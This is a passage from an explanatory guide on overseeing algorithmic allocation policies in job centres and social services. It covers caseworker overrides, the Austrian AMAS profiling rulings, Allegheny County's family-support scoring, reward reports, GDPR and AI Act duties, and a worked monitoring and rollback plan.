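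But the same tests can compare programmes of different sizes and designs. Zezulka and Genin simulated up to five times as many places and found that the advantage of the ordinary risk score over the constrained ones grew. By the same rough arithmetic as before, giving women five times the original number of vocational and computer places would narrow the gap by about 3.4 points, almost closing it. This assumes that the courses would work as well for many more people, which is doubtful if the graduates compete for the same jobs, and training can't create jobs where there are none.

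The objection is therefore a good reason to compare more options, but not to abandon the tests. An assessor should include at least one option with more places and one that spends the same money on a different kind of help.

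## Oversight: caseworkers, documentation and law

An assessor can show that a policy treats some clients badly, but only the agency can change it. Many agencies rely on caseworkers to reject the policy's bad suggestions. This catches some mistakes, but not a badly chosen reward, whose effects show only across many clients and several years. To find and correct a bad reward, an agency needs good records, a published account of what the policy is meant to achieve, and someone with the authority to switch the policy off.

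### What a caseworker can correct

Suppose the policy suggests an evening forklift course for Maria. Her counsellor knows she looks after a sick parent in the evenings, and finds her a daytime course instead. The counsellor can also add a certificate missing from her record, or notice that she is about to be evicted and needs help with that first.

Staff had a lot to correct in the scores produced by AMAS, the Austrian profiling system. In a judgment on the system, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), listed ten kinds of data used for each score, including age group, sex, education, health and career history. The score left out motivation, addiction, debt and housing. It also used only three levels of education, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press account of a later judgment.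 An adviser who had just interviewed someone could take these missing details into account.

A bad reward is much harder to notice. Suppose a policy maximises jobs within 90 days by steering people into temporary work, and this lowers the share in work after two years from 50% to 46%. A counsellor with 100 such clients would expect 46 to be in work instead of 50, but chance typically moves that number by about 5. Most of the clients would have left the caseload by then, and each suggestion would have looked sensible at the time because the client got a job. If the agency compared two randomly chosen groups of 10,000, the standard error of the difference would be 0.7 percentage points, so the 4-point loss would be obvious.

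Counsellors may still notice a pattern, such as clients returning from the same employer every few months, before it appears in the statistics. Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families*, recommends regularly passing what front-line workers notice to the people who maintain a model. These reports could help all clients, not only the one for whom a counsellor rejects a suggestion.

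### How staff respond to a score

Critics worry that staff will accept whatever a computer suggests, but staff may also ignore its suggestions. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States where teams decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A predictive model gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. Because of a technical limitation, the county's software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones.

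Haim and Vaithianathan compared how morning and afternoon decisions changed once the score was available, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. With the score, teams took up fewer low-risk reports and assigned more of the remaining cases to a less intrusive track. Decisions about higher-risk reports didn't change detectably. The effects were small and faded over time, which the researchers attribute to office routines and workers' discretion.

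The study measures the effect of making the score available, whether or not a team looked at it. Staff who attended both kinds of meeting might also have carried habits from the morning into the afternoon, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

The law required the team to consider the allegation in the current report. The model used the family's history but not that allegation, so the team could disagree with the score without being mistaken. An agency therefore can't treat its override rate as proof that staff are careless or that the model is good.

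Results elsewhere vary. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in which a similar tool reduced hospital-reported injuries and narrowed racial and economic gaps in intervention. Another study they review found that front-line staff deliberately softened an algorithm's recommendations. A third found that the effect on poorer families differed between counties in the same state.

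A job centre could measure how much its counsellors rely on the policy's suggestions by hiding the suggestions for a random share of clients. Comparing decisions between the two groups would show how much the suggestions change what counsellors do, and comparing later employment would show whether the change helps. Comparing clients whose counsellor followed the suggestion with the rest would mislead, because counsellors override the suggestion for unusual clients. The Swiss placement officers didn't know which recommendations came from GeoMatch, which protected that trial from bias, but staff in daily practice need to know which recommendations come from an algorithm.

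### When overrides are limited

Caseworkers can't override a rule as often as they like, because housing fills up, managers ask questions, and writing a justification takes time. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this limit as a budget of overrides that a caseworker uses over a fixed period.

In each round of their model, two households need the same place. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off. The caseworker can override the rule when the other household would gain more, and $\Delta$ is the difference in gain. With $\tau$ rounds left, including the present one, and $k$ overrides left, the best policy is to override if there is a positive gain and

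$$\Delta \ge V(\tau-1,k)-V(\tau-1,k-1)$$

Here $V$ is the expected total welfare from the remaining rounds. The right side is the value of saving an override for later, so it works like the minimum gain for the last training place.

Suppose a caseworker can override the default only once in two rounds, and the default is the best choice half the time. The next table compares two situations. In both, overriding a wrong default gains 4 weeks of stable housing on average, but the gains are spread differently.

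| | Similar gains | Rare large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when the default is wrong | Always 4 weeks | 1 week in nine cases out of ten, 31 weeks in the tenth |
| Value of saving the override | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Chance of using it in round 1 | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of using it in round 2 | 25% | 47.5% |

The caseworker whose gains are similar uses the override at the first opportunity. The caseworker whose gains vary widely usually waits, because a gain of 1 week isn't worth giving up the chance of 31. Multiplying every gain by ten wouldn't change either choice, because the value of waiting would also rise tenfold. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a wide family of distributions. Two offices with the same resources may override at different rates because their gains are spread differently.

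The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing. Because the caseworkers had no algorithm to override, the researchers fitted a small decision tree to 34 facts about each household and counted departures from the tree's prediction as overrides.

A typical increase of 4.4 in the number of people leaving transitional housing in the previous week was associated with 19% lower odds that caseworkers would place a household in a shelter against the tree's prediction. A typical increase of 5.7 departures from shelters was associated with 16% higher odds of such a placement. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. They were also higher in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in November or December.

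The link with vacancies fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that staff use whatever is available. Mondays may be different because difficult cases wait over the weekend. The tree leaves out facts that caseworkers knew, so some of the "overrides" may be ordinary practice that it did not predict.

Agencies should record course vacancies alongside overrides, because counsellors who accept every suggestion in a month when all the courses are full may have had nothing better to offer. An agency that caps overrides at, say, 5% of decisions should expect staff to save some for emergencies, so the override rate will understate how often they disagree with the suggestions.

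### What to document and publish

Someone outside the agency can challenge a reward only if they know what it is. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose, whose owners keep updating it while the system is in use. The proposal covers any system that people repeatedly update with new data, even if nobody calls it reinforcement learning.

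A common alternative is the model card, a short description of a model's purpose and accuracy. Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new card after each update isn't enough. Cards don't record why the designers chose a learning system, what they expected of it or what evidence would change their minds. A series of updates can also shift benefits from one group to another, even if each one looks harmless.

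Lambert and colleagues describe a reward report with six parts, followed by a log of changes. The parts cover basic details of the system, what it is meant to optimise and why, whom it affects, how it works technically, how its owners evaluate it, and how they will maintain it. The published examples include a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller, so a welfare agency would have to adapt the format.

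For an imaginary job centre, the main entries might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward | Extra months in paid work over two years, minus a charge for cost |
| Rejected alternatives | Jobs within 90 days, because this favours short jobs; benefit savings, because these rise when people give up valid claims |
| Data | Registrations from 2019 to 2023; no record of care for relatives; few people over 60 took courses |
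| Policy class | A points system with eight facts about the client; it can't reduce or stop a benefit |
| Expected effect | 0.3 extra months per client, with a plausible range from −0.1 to 0.7, and the same estimate for each main group |
| Monitoring | Results every quarter, including bad ones, and the number of people followed |
| Conditions for stopping | The findings that end the policy's use, and the person who must act on them |
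| Changes | Date, reason, expected effect and approver of each new version |

The rejected alternatives may be the most useful entry, although they are easy to leave out. If a new manager proposes counting jobs found within 90 days because the results arrive sooner, staff can look up why their predecessors decided against it. The agency should also record the expected effect before launch, so that nobody can later claim a disappointing result was planned.

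Veale gives Allegheny County similar advice. He recommends publishing the model or, if that would reveal personal data, its main inputs, logic, objective and performance for different groups. He also recommends giving people an explanation on request, but warns against relying on this, because they would be mothers who had just given birth and were probably struggling, and they shouldn't have to audit the county's software. Researchers, journalists and civil society groups have more time and expertise, so he suggests giving them access too.

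If an agency publishes its rule, clients and training providers may change their behaviour to score more points. But a rule that can't be published for this reason is easy to game, and staff or providers may work it out anyway.

### Approving and appealing a policy that keeps learning

A fixed policy can give Maria different answers in March and June because the budget has changed, but the rule stays the same, and anyone can check what it gives for each budget. A policy that keeps learning may give a different answer because the rule has changed, even if her record and the budget haven't.

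| | Fixed policy | Policy that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Officials approve one rule | Officials approve a way of changing the rule, and limits on the changes |
| Explanation | The published rule and the client's record are enough | Staff also need the version used that day, and the probability of each option if it chose at random |
| Appeal | A reviewer applies the same rule to the corrected record | A reviewer first has to restore the old version, then decide whether a newer one should count |

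Suppose the policy refuses Maria a course in March, and a reviewer hears her appeal in June, when the newest version would offer her one. The reviewer could use the March version to check whether staff made a mistake at the time, or the June version to see what she would get if she registered now. The agency should decide in advance which version reviewers should use, or they will treat similar people differently. One reasonable rule is to correct any mistake under the old version and let her apply again under the new one.

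The agency needs to explain random choices honestly. If the policy sent Maria to a job club partly to gather data on how well job clubs work, the agency could not truthfully tell her that the club suited her best. It could instead say that the two options looked about equally good and that it chose between them by lottery.

Appeals can also distort what the policy learns. People who appeal may be more persistent than others, and persistence may help them find work. If the data show only that they took a course and did well, the course will look better than it is. The agency should therefore record that a reviewer chose the course.

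Lambert and colleagues point out that a learning system's behaviour depends on its current settings, its stored data and its surroundings, which all affect one another. This makes it hard to find the cause of a failure. A job centre can avoid much of the problem by letting the program learn separately and releasing a fixed version every quarter. It would lose little, because employment results take months. Continuous learning makes more sense for choosing between reminder letters, where results arrive within days and a mistake does little harm.

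### Austria's jobseeker profiling

AMAS used regression, not reinforcement learning, to estimate a jobseeker's chance of working a certain number of days within a set period. It then sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low prospects. The Austrian employment service, AMS, planned to make advisers use it from January 2021. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned its use from that date unless AMS found a suitable legal basis.

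The authority objected that the law didn't expressly allow this kind of profiling. It also doubted that AMS's internal guidelines would stop advisers from simply adopting the score. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It considered it sufficient that advisers had the final say, and treated the risk that they would routinely copy the score as separate from whether the processing was lawful.

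Three years later, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that judgment. It rejected the authority's objections to the legal basis because the employment service's statute lists in detail the data it may collect. But two weeks earlier, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks, the EU's Court of Justice had held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank's choice depends decisively on it. So the caseworker's formal right to decide was no longer enough to settle the AMAS case.

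The Federal Administrative Court examined the advisers' role again and ruled for AMS in September 2025. According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers always interviewed the client first and were authorised, or even obliged, to depart from the score when their own assessment differed. The software couldn't overwrite their corrections. Offices monitored how often advisers changed scores so that managers could step in if someone accepted every one. Ombudsmen handled complaints.

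AMS had piloted the system but never made it compulsory, so the court couldn't see how these safeguards would work in everyday use nationwide. The court ruled only on whether the system was lawful, not on whether it helped jobseekers. The low-prospects group could still use 90–95% of support measures, but not expensive specialised training. An adviser could move an individual out of that group but couldn't change which measures the group could use.

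AMS's statement on the ruling, *Datenschutz und Innovation vereinbar* (2025), puts the loss at about €2.5 million, because the ban forced the agency to delete almost everything in autumn 2020. AMS won't revive the system and sees the case as a sign of hostility to technology. The case also shows why an agency should settle the legal questions, including how much weight staff may give a score, before training staff and rebuilding services around it.

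### Family support in Allegheny County

The programme that Veale reviewed in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also used a prediction system. The county planned to score families at a hospital where about 6,000 women give birth each year and to offer extra support to the 240 families with the greatest predicted need. It wanted to reach people before a crisis, because about 65% of the children who died in the county had never come to the attention of its human services department.

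Veale was concerned that the score was the only way into the programme. A family that had just moved to the county might have no records and therefore a low score, and no caseworker would ever see the family to override the decision. He recommended a second route based on the judgment of people such as trained health workers. A job centre that uses a restless bandit to choose whom to phone has the same problem, and could reserve a few calls each week for clients picked by counsellors.

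Because the support was voluntary, a wrong score did less harm than it would have if it had triggered an investigation. Veale asked the county to promise never to use the score for investigations, and to monitor whether it led to more surveillance of the families it selected. A caseworker can't stop a county from turning a support tool into an investigative one, so the county's leaders have to set the limits.

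The county also planned a randomised trial in which 110 high-scoring families a year would get only the ordinary services. The plan drew objections, and similar ones had helped to shelve an earlier project in New Zealand. Veale suggested comparing families at other hospitals, or letting families in the comparison group ask for a separate assessment. Either would be easier to defend to the families but would make the result harder to interpret, so oversight has to cover the evaluation as well as the system.

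### The law in late 2026

In the European Union, the main limit already in force is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The last exception is the most relevant to a public agency, and such a law must let people ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to health data, which AMAS used.

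After the SCHUFA ruling, an agency can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve". The ranking probably plays the decisive role if counsellors just phone the ten people at the top of a list, but probably not if they review all the clients and often choose differently. Whether the client is significantly affected is a separate question. Losing a course place or a benefit might well have a significant effect, but it's less clear whether missing one phone call would.

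Genuine human involvement can reduce a client's right to an explanation. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In a June judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) held that this right applies only to automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. If an adviser considers a score but does not rely on it decisively, the client may therefore have no right under Article 15 to learn how the score works, though the agency should still explain it.

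The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, according to the Austrian data protection authority's *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), so an agency needs to check the current text before launch.

The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Its employment category covers recruiting and managing workers, so it would include tools that filter candidates for an employer. A tool that chooses courses for jobseekers fits that category less well. A separate category covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A policy that influences benefit cuts clearly belongs there, and one that controls access to important employment services may too. A system in either category that profiles people counts as high-risk even if its role is minor.

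These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used in employment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The duties include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight, and public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Staff in charge of oversight must be able to disregard the system's output or stop the system.

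Under the act, providers of systems that keep learning can specify permitted changes in the original assessment. Making those changes later doesn't require a new assessment, but making other changes may. This favours policies with a narrow, documented range of updates.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not the provinces, which run much of the country's job training. Before using an automated decision system, a department must complete and publish an assessment that places it at one of four levels of impact. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Unlike Article 22, the directive also covers systems that only assist an official.

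### A worked review

Suppose a national service registers 20,000 people a year and introduces a fixed policy that suggests courses, subsidies and job clubs. It randomly assigns 2,000 of them to the previous rule as a comparison group. The numbers and thresholds below are illustrative.

| When | Who | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The ministry | The reward, the weights for different groups and the actions that the policy may never take |
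| Before launch | Lawyers and the data protection officer | The legal basis, the weight staff will give suggestions, and the routes for explanation and appeal |
| Before launch | Evaluators who didn't build the policy | Its estimated effect on records not used to train it |
| Before launch | Counsellors | Its suggestions for 200 past clients, with reasons for each disagreement |
| Before launch | The technical team | Whether they can restore the previous rule within a day |
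| Monthly | The operations manager | Overrides and their reasons, alongside free places in each office |
| Monthly | The technical team | Missing data, changes in the mix of clients, and whether the approved version is running |
| Monthly | The ombudsman | Complaints, appeals and explanations that staff couldn't give |
| Monthly | Evaluators | Abandoned claims in both groups, and a sample of recorded job placements |
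| Yearly | An outside assessor | Impact, signs that the policy exploits its reward, and fairness between groups |
| Yearly | The ministry | Whether the reward still reflects what the programme is for |

One month's employment results can reliably reveal only a large drop in employment. Each month, about 1,500 new clients come under the policy and 167 under the previous rule, and half of clients normally find work. With these numbers, the policy would have to lower employment by around 11 percentage points for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With a full year's clients, a drop of 3.3 points is enough.

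Monthly checks also produce false alarms, just as multiple fairness comparisons do. If the twelve tests are independent, a 0.4% significance level for each test keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%. At that level, a rise in abandoned claims from 10% to 25% would still almost certainly show up within a month.

The agency should agree its responses before launch:

| Finding | Response |
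|---|---|
| The policy takes a forbidden action, or an unapproved version is running | Return to the previous rule the same day |
| An essential data source fails | Return until the data are correct |
| Abandoned claims are higher under the policy at the 0.4% level | Return while evaluators investigate |
| An office accepts over 98% of suggestions, or rejects over 30% | Investigate, but keep the policy |
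| Jobs within 90 days rise, but the estimated impact after a year is zero or negative | Stop expanding the policy and check whether it exploits its reward |
| The whole 95% confidence interval for the impact after a year is below zero | Return to the previous rule |
| Nobody completes the yearly review within 14 months | The policy's approval expires |

Someone who didn't build the policy should have the authority to order the return without the developers' agreement. The first full set of one-year results arrives two years after launch, because people who register in December need another year of follow-up. Until then, the ministry should limit the policy to decisions where a mistake is easy to reverse.

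An agency that returns to the previous rule also needs a plan for people already receiving help. Clients who have started a course should normally finish it, and staff should review recent refusals. Evaluators should keep following both groups afterwards, because some of the harm or benefit may appear later.
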